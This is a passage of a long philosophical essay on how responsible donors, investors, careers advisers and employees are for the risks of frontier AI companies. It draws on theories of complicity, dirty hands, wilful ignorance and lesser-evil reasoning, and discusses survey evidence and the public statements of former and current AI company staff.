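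| Interest | She wants to avoid a catastrophe, but also wants her gift to look wise. | He wants the same, but his record looks better if his recruits do well. | She wants to stay alive, and likes the product. |
| Collective ability | She can organise other donors. | He can reach thousands of readers and the people he has already placed. | She can do little unless a union or consumer group takes up the issue. |

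The donor contributed more in the past, but the adviser may need to do more now because he still affects what happens each month. One critic complained that 80,000 Hours was listing jobs in IT support and product development at OpenAI and Anthropic without warning readers about the companies' conduct. The charity removed one of the jobs he identified and kept most of the others. Whether or not those listings were wrong, the charity could easily have added a warning. By Young's measures, it is therefore reasonable to expect more from the charity than from a customer.

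A customer's responsibility is small but not zero. She might write to her representative or back a campaign for safety laws, but it would be strange to expect her to devote her life to the problem just because she uses a chatbot.

Young's critics worry that her model is too lenient on people who deserve blame. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* argues that it plays down the guilt of the American people for re-electing George W. Bush and so continuing the Iraq war. Martha Nussbaum objected, in her foreword to Young's last book, that someone who ignores a responsibility for long enough eventually becomes guilty of ignoring it. That seems right, and it applies to supporters. If the donor learns that the company has become reckless and does nothing for five years, she can't keep saying that her responsibility concerns only the future.

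### Whom experts hold responsible

Experts on AI risk mostly hold developers and governments responsible for addressing it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The experts rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing 24 risks, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily).

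Developers of general-purpose AI received a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks, and governments, regulators and standards bodies usually received the same. People affected by AI who don't necessarily use it received 2 or 3 for most risks, although the experts considered them and AI users the most vulnerable. One participant said that affected people lack "both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk".

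The study did not ask about investors, donors, endorsers or careers advisers. The other actors it covered were specialised developers, companies that deploy AI, companies that provide computing power or data, and AI users. The experts rated users as moderately responsible at most. Many customers count as users, but we can't infer from that rating how the experts would have rated an early investor. A single score combined how much an actor ought to do, how much it could do and how far it caused the harm, so we can't tell from a high score whether an expert blamed developers for the danger or just thought they were best placed to reduce it.

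The experts agreed most about who was primarily responsible and least about who was moderately responsible, a group that would probably include many supporters. Saeri and colleagues warn that when many actors share responsibility, it can end up with nobody. They recommend that primary responsibility stay with developers and governments, while others provide extra protection. On that approach, the company remains just as responsible when a supporter takes on some responsibility.

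### Is the AI safety community responsible?

Many of the worried supporters know each other and belong to a loose network of researchers, donors, charities and online writers, often called the AI safety community. It overlaps with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Oliver Habryka ran shared offices for this community. When he explained why he was closing them, he said he thought the community had played a substantial part in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. He also said he would feel better if none of the three companies existed, though he was quite uncertain about this.

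Some evidence supports Habryka's claim. Jaan Tallinn was an early investor in both DeepMind and Anthropic, and OpenAI received a grant from Open Philanthropy. The community also had less direct influence, since some people who read warnings about powerful AI decided they should build it first. A writer whose warnings had this effect may have helped cause the race, but she is not complicit in it if she had no reason to expect that response. The funders, by contrast, knew that the companies they funded were building AI.

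H. D. Lewis would have judged each writer and funder separately. In *Collective Responsibility* (1948), he considered it especially certain that nobody can be morally responsible for what another person does. Marion Smiley, in *From Moral Agency to Collective*, thinks that groups such as corporations, clubs and nations can themselves be responsible, but that we can't divide this responsibility among their members. The AI safety community is a poor candidate for this kind of responsibility because it has no membership list, no officers and no way of making decisions. Open Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours do make decisions, so they are easier to hold responsible.

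Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher of law, allowed for looser cases. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* describes his four types, each of which may fit part of the community.

- People may be liable without being at fault, as when an employer pays for damage done by a careless driver. Newcomers to the community might owe some help in reducing the danger, even though they arrived after the companies were founded.
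- Many people may share a fault that does harm in only a few cases. Plenty of people drive home drunk, but only some of them hit anyone. Similarly, some members would gladly have invested in Anthropic if they had been rich.
- Everyone's fault may contribute to the harm, as in a gang of robbers. This fits the early investors, if investing was wrong.
- A group may be at fault although no individual is. Feinberg imagined a carload of train passengers who let one armed robber take their money. Together they could have stopped him, but nobody had a duty to rush at him alone. The 300 investors may be in this position if none of them could have organised the others.

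In *Collective Responsibility* (1987), Hannah Arendt agreed with Feinberg that people can be responsible for things they haven't done, but not guilty of them, and complained that people often confuse the two. A student who joins the community in 2026 has no reason to feel guilty about an investment made in 2021. But if she accepts the community's grants, advice and contacts, it seems fair to ask her to help with the problems it has left behind.

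Because the community is loosely organised, it is also easy for everyone to assume that someone else has checked whether a developer deserves support. A job applicant may trust a careers adviser, who trusts his friends at the company, who trust its leaders because the leaders know more. To address the problem of many hands, Thompson proposes giving named people the job of finding faults in an organisation and getting them corrected, so that we know whom to blame if those people fail. Donors and careers charities could do something similar by paying one person to investigate each developer and publish the findings. Thompson admits that this adds another person to those who share responsibility, but the investigator would have a clearly defined job.

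## Do good intentions excuse a contribution?

A careers adviser who learns that a company he recommended has been reckless will probably say that he meant well. He might mean that he was right to recommend it, or that he was wrong to but should not be blamed. People who say this rarely make clear which they mean.

Suppose you see smoke pouring from your neighbour's kitchen, so you break a window, climb in and put out a fire. You have a *justification*, a reason that makes a normally wrong act permissible. Now suppose the smoke was coming from a barbecue behind the house. You meant just as well, but you shouldn't have broken the window. Because anyone might have made the same mistake, you have an *excuse*, a reason to blame you less, or not at all, for a wrong act.

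Some philosophers would call the second act justified too, because it was reasonable on your evidence. Either way, the two cases differ in what you should do next. After the fire, you could tell the neighbour that you would do the same again. After the barbecue, you should apologise, pay for the window and not break any more. Similarly, an engineer who discovers that her company has been making the world more dangerous may have an excuse for the work she did before she found out, but not for continuing it afterwards.

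### Three views of intention

The best-known theory on which intentions help to justify an act is the doctrine of double effect, which theologians trace to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defence. According to this doctrine, we may sometimes cause a harm that we foresee but don't intend, even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as our goal or as a means to it. The act must not be wrong in itself, and the good it does must be large enough to make up for the harm. The usual example compares two pilots. One bombs an arms factory, knowing that the explosion will kill people who live nearby. The other kills the same number of people with his bombs to frighten their government into surrendering. The second pilot needs the deaths to achieve his goal, whereas the first would be glad if nobody were nearby.

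The worried donor is like the first pilot, since she would be delighted if the company's model turned out to be harmless. But she may intend more than she admits. If the company stays ahead by cutting its safety testing from six months to two, she may say that she wants only the lead, but the shorter testing is how the company gets it. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett showed how far such redescriptions can go. The second pilot could say that he doesn't need the civilians to die, only to seem dead until the war is over.

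Even if the donor's intentions are acceptable, she still has to show that the good she hopes for makes up for the risk, and her kindness is not evidence that it does.

Michael Walzer argued in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that it isn't enough for soldiers not to want the harm they cause. They must also try to reduce it, accepting some danger to themselves. He discussed a British soldier in the First World War whose job was to throw bombs into cellars where Germans might be hiding. The soldier and a comrade shouted into one cellar first, though this would have warned any Germans inside, and a young woman came out. By this standard, an employee who fears a catastrophe should be willing to risk her popularity or a promotion to make it less likely.

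Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon doubted that intentions usually affect what is permissible. Thomson imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory next to a children's hospital. It would be absurd to reply that it depends on his intentions, because he needs to know about the factory, the hospital and the war. Scanlon, in *Moral Dimensions* (2008), suggested that we confuse whether someone may do a thing with whether she decided well. If a man rescues a drowning child only to impress her rich parents, he does what he should, but we think less of him.

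On this view, if a kind investor and a greedy one buy the same number of shares at the same price, they either both act permissibly or both act wrongly, though the kind one may be a better person. Scanlon allowed that intentions can matter indirectly, because they affect what people go on to do. An engineer who joined to prevent a disaster may be more likely to report a failed safety test than one who joined for the bonus. But the reporting makes the difference in that case, and she can't count it in her favour if she never does it.

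On Kutz's account, a good motive doesn't excuse a supporter who intends to do her part in the developer's work, just as wanting to end the war sooner doesn't excuse an airman who took part in the bombing of Dresden.

Thomson's view seems the most useful to someone deciding whether to support a developer. If a training run puts everyone in unjustified danger, a supporter's good intentions don't make it permissible.

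### Which excuses remain?

Suppose supporting the developer was wrong. Philosophers since Aristotle have treated ignorance and force as the main excuses for wrongdoing, and most other excuses are versions of these.

People usually aren't to blame for harm they didn't know they were risking, unless they are to blame for not knowing. Holly Smith's *Culpable Ignorance* (1983) gives the example of a doctor who blinds a premature baby by giving it too much oxygen. He didn't know that this was dangerous, but only because he hadn't kept up with his medical journals. Someone who already believes that a developer may cause a catastrophe can't plead ignorance of the danger. She might still not know about something more specific, such as a failed test that managers hid from her, and that ignorance would be a good excuse.

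She might also be wrong about morality. Perhaps she believes that a company may endanger people without their consent if doing so lowers the total risk. Gideon Rosen thinks moral ignorance can excuse wrongdoing, as with an ancient Hittite lord who owned slaves in a society where nobody questioned slavery. Elizabeth Harman thinks people who act on false moral beliefs are often still blameworthy. Even on Rosen's view, the Hittite is excused only because he isn't to blame for his ignorance, and most worried supporters, unlike him, have heard the objections to what AI companies do.

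Few contributors can claim duress. Nobody forces an investor to buy shares, and a skilled programmer can usually find other work. An engineer whose visa depends on her job has a better claim, but duress excuses less as the harm gets worse. English courts do not accept it as a defence to murder, even from an accomplice.

That leaves reasonable mistake, which is probably the most promising excuse. A supporter might have had good evidence that the company made everyone safer, but turned out to be wrong. The excuse is weaker if she expected she might be wrong. In one online argument, a researcher who works on making Anthropic's models more capable said he thought his work reduced the risk of extinction overall, but he put the chance that it was a horrible and immensely harmful mistake at about 25 per cent.

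This is unusually honest, and it makes the excuse of mistake harder to use. A man who bets the rent on a losing horse can't excuse himself to his landlord by saying he picked the wrong horse. He knew it might lose, so he has to defend the bet. Likewise, if the researcher's work does prove harmful, he would have to show that a one-in-four chance of doing immense harm was worth taking. So people who already fear a catastrophe mostly can't rely on the excuse of mistake, and would have to show that they were justified in taking the risk.

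Good intentions might still excuse an error about the odds. If a contributor thought the chance of harm was 25 per cent when it was really 60, we would want to know how carefully he had checked.

### Is there a duty to check?

The researcher objected to people calling AI company staff evil. He thought most were either ordinary people who told themselves a vague story about doing good, or principled people trying hard to improve the world. In his view, working at an AI company took less of a moral failing than working at a tobacco company, even if the effects could be much worse, because most AI company staff didn't believe they were doing harm.

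A critic replied that ignorance doesn't remove responsibility. If you help elect a politician who seems principled and he causes thousands of deaths, you bear some responsibility for cleaning up. The critic added that the law can hold employers liable for harm done by their staff, and sellers liable for false statements made in good faith. But these examples, like the guest's dropped glass, mostly concern who should put things right rather than who is to blame.

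The researcher then accepted a narrower accusation, saying it was reasonable to accuse people at major AI companies of something like negligence or wilful ignorance. He said this might be the main moral failing of many of them, but still denied that it made them evil.

A negligent person takes less care than a reasonable person would. A wilfully ignorant person suspects that something is wrong and avoids finding out. American courts sometimes treat wilful ignorance as knowledge. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man who had driven a car into the country from Mexico with 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. The jury could convict him even if he didn't know what was in the compartment, as long as he had deliberately avoided finding out.

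Choosing not to know something isn't always a fault. *Embodied Irrationality?* separates wilful ignorance from the avoidance of particular facts, and mentions patients who would rather not learn whether they carry the gene for a hereditary illness. Such a patient mostly protects herself from worry, whereas an employee who never asks how her company tests its models does so at other people's risk.

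Another critic thought AI staff had less excuse than tobacco workers because they were clever, most had heard the arguments, and their own chief executives had admitted the danger. He said tobacco kills about 8 million people a year, while superintelligent AI could kill 8 billion. The researcher answered that such calculations don't apply to people who don't believe in the danger. He compared these staff to nineteenth-century campaigners for communism, who he thought were not unusually wicked. In his view, refusing to consider serious arguments was a real fault, but most people would do the same.

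The first critic replied that most people don't do it in jobs with so much power over others. This seems right. We mind if a pilot ignores the weather forecast, but not if a passenger does. The researcher's defence also doesn't cover worried supporters, since they believe in the danger.

In a separate exchange, one participant argued that anyone who gives a company a large amount of support must investigate whether it is working towards something terrible. He thought that for Anthropic's staff this included speaking up if their leaders lobbied against regulation. He didn't think they were all bad people, and he thought some of their research might be very helpful.

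His opponent denied that people have a duty to avoid organisations that might distort their thinking. At 23, he had agreed to work on a secret project at an AI safety institute, knowing that this put his judgement at risk, and he still thought the risk had been sensible. He also thought pressure from staff could do harm, because people in AI safety often hold strong but rather arbitrary opinions about what a company must never do. Yet he believed Anthropic's leaders had been either dishonest or negligently bad at predicting whether they would push AI forward.

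A young researcher may risk distorting his own judgement, but if that leads him to help endanger other people, they bear the risk too. So it is reasonable to expect him to check his judgement, and to check it more carefully when more is at stake.

The investor's $10 million added 410 expected deaths if the developer was increasing the danger. If 40 hours of reading beforehand had a one-in-fifty chance of revealing this and changing her mind, it would have saved about eight lives on average (410 ÷ 50). The numbers are invented, and she can't learn for certain from reading whether the developer makes the world safer, but a week is a short time to spend for that benefit. A customer who pays $20 a month has much less reason to spend a week reading.

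### Zarkesh's letter

Supporters who check may still judge what they find unfairly. A week after Anthropic's shares began trading, Shaya Zarkesh (2026) described doing this himself in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. He had joined Anthropic in October 2024, helped train models to operate computers and later led a team that built research infrastructure. He resigned about three months before writing the letter, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

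Zarkesh thinks that Anthropic's founders sincerely wanted AI to be in the hands of people who understood the risks and would make sacrifices to avoid them, and he is confident that Amodei cares immensely about the world. He argues that belief in the company's goodness causes the trouble. If you think your company is more likely than its rivals to do good, you have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and each compromise on safety that protects its lead then looks like something you owe the world. He became disturbed by how much it seemed to take for Anthropic to risk falling behind.

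He sees this in how the company's strategy changed. At first it was unsure whether to work on making AI more capable at all. Later it planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up. Eventually it came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. He adds that competition also weakened its safety policies, including its commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions.

Zarkesh believes Anthropic has sped up the race by advancing the frontier and pressuring OpenAI and Google. He also thinks it has helped China through distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a stronger one. He is more concerned that Anthropic's distrust of its rivals and of China has made cooperation harder.

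He argues that the company needs that distrust. Much of its case for racing is that nobody else can be trusted to lead, so the more charitably its staff view OpenAI, the harder it is for them to defend their own work. Individuals who think of themselves as altruists also find it very painful to consider that their work may be harmful, and thinking better of their rivals forces them to consider it. He says he recognised the extent of his own motivated reasoning (arguing oneself towards a conclusion one already wants) only after he had left.

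Zarkesh's test case is OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how badly a model predicts text. Companies usually keep these figures private, and publishing them might help to set a shared limit on the speed of development. Zarkesh calls the disclosure "a true olive branch". He admits that OpenAI may have chosen a measure that suits it, and that the figures are only a rough guide to how much harm a model could do. But he says that people will have reasonable objections to any measure, and that even Anthropic may struggle to tell its sound objections from those motivated by competition.

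He also gives Anthropic "a great deal of credit" for setting precedents for safety and transparency, publishing valuable alignment research, working with politicians on regulation and raising awareness of the risks. More recently, it let in outside evaluators, delayed the start of its next big training run and moved a substantial number of researchers from improving its models to working on safety. He accepts that a leading company can influence the others, and thinks Anthropic is now in an extraordinary position to do good if it questions some of the beliefs that got it there.

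The letter is one man's account, and someone who has resigned has a motive to think he was right to go. Zarkesh had also spent the three months since he resigned talking to people at rival companies, people in AI safety and journalists. His argument doesn't show that OpenAI is trustworthy, since a belief can be convenient and still be true. But it does give Anthropic's staff a reason to test what they believe about their rivals.

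Suppose an employee thinks there is a 25 per cent chance that a rival is sincere about safety. The rival then publishes secret data, which she thinks a sincere company would be twice as likely to do as an insincere one. Her odds should rise from 1:3 to 2:3, or a 40 per cent chance. If she decides that an insincere company would have published the data just as readily, she stays at 25 per cent, and she can repeat this with every good thing the rival does. She could guard against this by writing down beforehand what would count as evidence of sincerity and judging her own company by the same list.

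Her colleagues may not help her much, because people find it much easier to keep a biased belief when all their peers share it, according to *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*. Zarkesh experienced this among clever, well-meaning people who shared many of his biases. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research and left in February 2026, wrote that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions" (Global News, *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*). Staff with shares in the company also have a financial reason to think well of it.

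### Six dollars or five

Economists and psychologists have tested whether people avoid facts that would make it harder to be selfish. This research began with *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (Dana, Weber and Kuang, 2007), an experiment in which participants chose between two options. Option A gave the participant $6 and a stranger $1. Option B gave them $5 each. When participants could see all the payments, 74 per cent gave up a dollar and chose B.

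Other participants saw only their own payments. They knew that the stranger's payments were equally likely to be as above or reversed, in which case A was better for both. They could find out for free by clicking a button, but 44 per cent didn't. Among those whose interests conflicted with the stranger's, only 37 per cent chose B. Everyone in that group who hadn't clicked took the $6.

Some people may not have clicked because it takes a little effort. Larson and Capra (2009), in a comment also called *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, replaced the button with two folders, so that participants had to open one whether or not they wanted to know. The results were similar, though the study had only 54 students, half of whom only received money.

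The best overall estimate comes from *Ignorance by choice* (Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, 2023), which combined 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. Linh Vu wrote for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology that people who chose to learn the consequences were 7 percentage points more generous than people whom the experimenters told. She argued that if those who didn't look had only been distracted, generous and selfish people would have been equally likely to look. But someone who would take the $6 in any case has no use for the information, so he may skip it without wanting an excuse.

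Tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) tried to separate these motives in *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*. Their 878 participants sometimes divided money between themselves and a charity, and sometimes between two charities, where they had nothing to gain by staying ignorant. When their own money was involved, 22.5 per cent stayed ignorant. When the choice was between fairness and a larger total for two charities, 20.4 per cent still did.

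| Study | Generous when they saw everything | Generous when they could avoid knowing | Chose not to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana, Weber and Kuang | 74% | 37% | 44% |
| Larson and Capra | 78% | 22% | 53% |
| Vu and colleagues (combined studies) | 55% | 39% | 40% |
| Tho Pesch and colleagues (self or charity) | 77% | 65% | 23% |

Only about 21 per cent of the people who stayed ignorant when their own money was at stake behaved as if they wanted an excuse. These people looked whenever they had nothing to gain, and were generous when they could see everything. A third never looked, which suggests inattention, and about a fifth seemed to dislike making hard choices. These motives are inferred from behaviour, and less generous people were more likely to drop out of the study, so the true share of excuse-seekers may be different.

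The results also vary widely. Grossman and Hua (2025), in *Willful ignorance in social decisions*, found that the share of participants who chose ignorance ranged from 16 to 73 per cent across 14 studies, and that some other experiments found no effect. Big Think noted that most participants in the combined studies came from Europe and the United States and made one-off decisions in a laboratory.

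No one has run this experiment on the staff or backers of an AI company, who have far more at stake than a dollar and can't learn what their support does by clicking a button. In Vu's figures, though, the chance to stay ignorant reduced generous choices from 55 to 39 per cent, even though learning the truth was free. A supporter who would have to spend a week finding out, and might have to give up her job over what she learned, has more reason to put off looking.

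Giving people the facts before they ask may help. Grossman and Hua describe an experiment in which far fewer people stayed ignorant of the other person's payment when they would see it unless they opted out. A careers charity could similarly put the strongest criticisms of a developer at the top of each job listing, where applicants who are merely inattentive would see them.

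## Can reducing harm from within justify taking part?

Suppose a supporter spends a week reading and concludes that the developer is doing wrong. She might still take a job there because she thinks she can make its models less dangerous than they would be without her. This is a *lesser-evil justification*, the claim that doing or aiding some harm is permissible because it prevents a much greater one. If it holds, joining would be right and not merely excusable. It can hold even if the company has no justification of its own.

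### Jim and the captives

Bernard Williams's story about Jim and the captain shows this defence at its strongest. Jim, who has come to South America to study plants, walks into a town square where soldiers have lined up twenty villagers to be shot as a warning to anyone thinking of protesting against the government. Since Jim is an honoured guest, the captain offers him the privilege of shooting one himself, and promises to free the rest if he does. If Jim declines, a soldier called Pedro will shoot all twenty. Jim realises that seizing a gun wouldn't work. The captives and the other villagers beg him to accept.

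If Jim accepts, he saves nineteen people, and the man he kills would have died anyway. He cannot save anyone without killing, and the people in danger want him to accept. The defence weakens if we change these facts. If Jim could have bribed the captain with his watch, he would have no good reason to shoot. If the captain wanted him to shoot a passer-by instead of a captive, Jim would be killing someone who would otherwise have lived, and many more people would tell him to refuse.

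Supporters of a careful AI developer can say that everyone is already in danger, because its rivals will risk our lives whether or not it exists.

But Jim acts once, whereas an employee takes a permanent job. If the captain offered Jim the same bargain every week for a year, Jim would shoot 52 people and save 988. But the captain may have rounded up twenty villagers only once a year before Jim came, and may now do it every week only because a respected foreigner makes his executions look merciful. In that case, 52 people die in a year when 20 would have died without Jim. He can't discover this by counting the people he saves each week. Critics of Anthropic similarly complain that its safety staff can see the dangers they remove from each model but not how much their presence speeds up the race.

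### Doing right and still being guilty

Utilitarians think that if Jim is right to shoot, he has done nothing wrong. Walzer (1973), in *Political Action*, thought that someone can do what is best overall and still do something wrong. He called this having dirty hands, after a play by Jean-Paul Sartre.

Walzer imagines a politician who wins office by promising to end a colonial war. When he arrives in the colony to negotiate, he learns that rebels have hidden bombs in apartment buildings, set to go off within a day. His side holds a rebel leader who probably knows where they are. The politician has always said that torture is wrong, and he still believes it when he orders the man tortured. Walzer thinks he may have done the right thing, but that he has committed a moral crime and ought to know it. Walzer says we know a moral politician "by his dirty hands," and that we would think less of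 this one if he felt only sad, or decided that the rule against torture didn't apply that day.

In a milder example, a decent candidate can win an important election only by promising school-building contracts to a dishonest ward boss, a local party organiser who controls votes. Walzer says that we want this candidate to make the deal precisely because he has scruples about it. People who welcome worried researchers inside AI companies often reason this way, preferring that the model be built by someone who is frightened of it. But scruples are useful to the rest of us only if they sometimes stop a person, since a candidate who agonises over every deal and then always agrees gives the ward boss the same contracts as one who never agonises.

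Walzer also discusses firing squads in which some of the rifles hold blanks, so that no soldier knows whether he killed anyone. If the execution is just, he sees no harm in this, because it spares innocent men from feeling guilty. But suppose a soldier thinks the victim is innocent and takes part anyway for some weighty reason. Walzer says that if the blanks comfort him, he can't have seriously believed the victim was innocent. An engineer who thinks a training run is wrong, but takes comfort in the thought that her own code probably made no difference, is like the soldier comforted by the blanks.

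This justification depends on how bad the alternative must be before someone may do wrong to prevent harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands* notes that Walzer's standard became stricter over time. In 1973, finding a few hidden bombs or winning an election was reason enough, but in his later work on war he allowed people to override the deepest moral rules only when a whole people or its way of life faced devastation. Human extinction would be bad enough to meet the stricter standard, though people who worry about it disagree about how near or likely it is. A looser standard would let almost any company with a bad enough rival do almost anything.

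Walzer's view doesn't oblige anyone to join. He says we probably have a right to avoid positions in which we might have to do terrible things, although good people sometimes have reason to give up that right.

Chiara Lepora faced a horrible version of this problem as a doctor. Soyo_Kim (2025), in *Lepora and Goodin (2013) On Complicity and Compromise (1)*, quotes the opening of her book with Robert Goodin, in which a young soldier in a war-torn country asks her whether he should use condoms when he commits rape. She said yes, since the woman would at least escape infection and pregnancy, but then wondered whether she had become complicit and whether she should have lied about condoms in the hope of deterring him. Lepora and Goodin hold that complicity is *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that it always counts against an act but other reasons may outweigh it. They think denying either point is unjust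 to people in Lepora's position. On their view, someone who chooses well has done the right thing even though the act is still *pro tanto* wrong, and Walzer would add that this person is guilty.

### The doctor and the tortured prisoner

In *The Tortured Patient*, Lepora and the philosopher Joseph Millum (2011) had already worked out what this means for doctors whom torturers ask for help. They assume that the torture is wrong, and ask the doctor to consider the consequences, the prisoner's wishes and how complicit she would be.

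In one of their cases, the authorities want a doctor to provide a certificate of fitness for a prisoner with a heart problem. She knows that they will use it to make his torture as "effective" and "safe" as possible. If she refuses, they will torture him anyway, and he may die.

The doctor can't justify writing the certificate by pointing to a promotion. A credible threat to kill her might excuse her, but Lepora and Millum expect doctors to accept moderate risks for their patients. The prisoner's survival counts heavily. She should also consider whether refusing would make it harder for the government to torture people, as a boycott by every doctor in the country might. But without real evidence that it would, she shouldn't neglect the prisoner.

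His wishes may still settle the matter. Only he can say whether he would rather live and face more torture or run a greater risk of dying, so she asks him in private. He says he wants to live. She should therefore write the certificate, but limit her complicity by mentioning his heart and leaving out anything else the torturers could use, such as his fear of death. Lepora and Millum compare two psychologists who report accurately on a prisoner. One writes that he suffers from anxiety. The other writes that he is terrified of spiders, which helps the interrogators far more because they can then shut him in a cramped box with insects.

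The doctor's intentions matter too. If she treats the prisoner because he asked her to, Lepora and Millum think she shares few of the torturers' aims. We can check this by asking what she would do if the authorities ordered a treatment he didn't want. A doctor who treats prisoners for her salary can't say that she never wanted anyone tortured, because she earns it by doing what the torturers tell her.

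Lepora and Millum compare the first doctor with Oskar Schindler, whose factories supplied the German war effort and who saved more than 1,200 Jewish workers from deportation and death. They think Schindler would have been mistaken to refuse complicity, since he would have lost the power to help those workers.

In *Complicity and torture*, the philosopher Henry Shue doubts that a torture doctor can reduce harm from within. He objects that the authorities control the place too completely for the doctor to do anything they don't require. He adds that the CIA's methods depended on disorienting prisoners, so nobody would let a doctor see one prisoner often enough to learn what the prisoner wanted. Lepora and Millum have one piece of evidence against this, a log from Guantanamo Bay in which a doctor examined a prisoner more than 25 times and talked with him on more than half of those visits. But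 the log doesn't show that the doctor could act on what he heard. If Shue is right about a particular prison, a doctor there can't justify taking part by claiming to reduce harm, because she helps the torturers and prevents nothing.

An AI company isn't a torture chamber, and a safety researcher is much freer than a prison doctor, but some of her work resembles the doctor's certificate. When she reports that a model has passed its tests, she may be protecting the public, but she is also clearing the model for sale. Unlike the doctor, she can't ask the people at risk what they want. She could instead consider, for example, whether the public would want the company to continue if it understood the danger.

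Lepora and Millum don't want medical associations to relax their ban on helping torturers, even though they think some doctors should break it. The ban condemns torture, and doctors who want to refuse can cite it. Lepora and Millum propose instead that a confidential ombudsman hear from doctors who took part under pressure, and that associations judge each case individually. People who fear AI could similarly keep a general rule against building dangerous systems while accepting that some individuals have good reasons to work inside the companies.

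### Keeping one's hands clean

Someone who holds the ideal of clean hands takes no part in wrongdoing, whatever others then do. In *Two views on political lesser evil*, Garcia Gibson (2018) reports knowing of no philosopher who forbids every lesser evil, down to a small lie that saves a life. But several have forbidden the worst ones. Alan Gewirth imagined terrorists who will explode a nuclear bomb over a distant city unless a lawyer named Abrams tortures his own mother to death. Gewirth thought Abrams must refuse and wouldn't be responsible for the deaths, because the terrorists' decision comes between his refusal and the explosion.

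Williams said something similar about Jim, although he thought Jim should probably shoot. In his view, utilitarians misdescribe a refusal when they treat Pedro's killings as something Jim does through Pedro. Pedro has his own intentions, and he would be the one who killed the villagers. Similarly, a researcher who stays out of AI companies doesn't cause a catastrophe that a reckless rival brings about.

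It doesn't follow that she may ignore it. Garcia Gibson imagines a driver trying to run over a man who can't see or hear the car. If you can easily push the man out of the way, you should, even though the driver would be the murderer. Gewirth could answer that pushing someone to safety, unlike torture, isn't evil. But he allowed that we should break a trivial promise if that would stop someone from killing hostages, so he accepted that other people's crimes can sometimes give us reason to do a small wrong. The clean-hands view is therefore more convincing as a limit on how much wrong we may do than as a ban on doing any.

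In *Moral Purity and the Lesser Evil* (1983), Thomas Hill concluded that we should do a lesser evil only if it prevents a substantially greater one. He observes that we would never face such choices if everyone else behaved well. According to Garcia Gibson, Hill gave four reasons against always doing the lesser evil. We want to treat other people with respect and care, and we want our actions to express our values. We also need to know roughly what our duties are, which is hard if other people's wrongdoing can suddenly change them. Finally, we need relationships in which people don't reserve the right to hurt each other whenever it would prevent something worse elsewhere.

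Garcia Gibson replies that the people we could have saved also deserve our respect, and that leaving them to die doesn't express good values either. He accepts Hill's points about predictable duties and close relationships, but only for private life. He argues that politicians gave up those protections when they sought office, so they must always do the lesser evil. If that is right, an engineer may turn down a job without proving that refusing it saves more lives than taking it would have. A chief executive who has chosen to make decisions on everyone's behalf has less freedom to refuse to be involved.

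Hill also responds to the objection that we shouldn't trade a certain evil for the uncertain prevention of another, saying that we should take the probabilities into account. But Garcia Gibson points out that we overrate our chances of success, especially when the lesser evil would also suit us. He adds that bias can affect what we count as evil. A corrupt politician may persuade herself that punishing thieves is cruel, and a professor with a secure post may find it easier to see that AI companies are wicked than someone whose contract is about to end.

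Critics often accuse people who refuse to take part of moral self-indulgence, meaning that they care more about their own record than about the victims. Blattberg, in *Dirty Hands*, quotes the version in Sartre's play, where Hoederer, a hardened Communist, taunts a young comrade: "How afraid you are to soil your hands!" Jonathan Glover thought much the same of anyone who would let nineteen people die to preserve their own integrity.

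Williams replied to the charge of self-indulgence in his 1976 essay *Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence*. He agreed that it fits a person whose real concern is with himself, such as someone who refuses to shoot because he likes to think of himself as a man who would never do such a thing. But a man who refuses because he can't bring himself to kill the villager in front of him is thinking about the villager. Williams held that integrity isn't a motive. People show it when they act on what they care about most deeply, and they don't have to be thinking about their integrity to do so.

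This seems a good answer to the charge about motives, but it doesn't tell us whether Jim should shoot, and the other nineteen captives could fairly ask why he isn't thinking about them. The charge can also apply to people who take part, since a researcher who enjoys seeing herself as the responsible adult who took the difficult job while the purists kept their hands clean is thinking about herself too.

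### Carlsmith's reasons for joining Anthropic

In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (November 2025), Joe Carlsmith explained why he was going to work for a company that he thought might help destroy humanity. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, mostly investigating the dangers of AI, and was joining Anthropic to help write its model spec, the document that sets out how Claude should think and behave.

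Carlsmith estimates a double-digit percentage chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys the entire human future. He thinks the company has a serious chance of causing this or playing an important part in it, and that everyone who works there "should face this fact directly". Having made this estimate, he can't later claim ignorance, but the estimate alone doesn't settle whether he should join, because a greater danger makes it both worse to contribute to the catastrophe and more valuable to help prevent it.

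He also thinks that nobody, including Anthropic, has an adequate plan for building *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities. He says the best available plan is to get lucky or to "get the AIs to solve the problem for us", using systems that we may not be able to check or trust. He doesn't think better medicine or faster growth could justify the risk at present. In his view, the only viable justification is that someone else will build superintelligence anyway. He says a wiser world wouldn't let any of these companies try.

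Someone can consistently believe that a better-prepared society would not allow companies to develop AI this way and still work for one of them. A town with a good fire brigade wouldn't let a man light a small fire to stop a forest fire, but without a brigade it may be the best he can do. Still, Carlsmith has given up every defence of the company except that it is the lesser evil, so his case depends on whether its presence makes things better.

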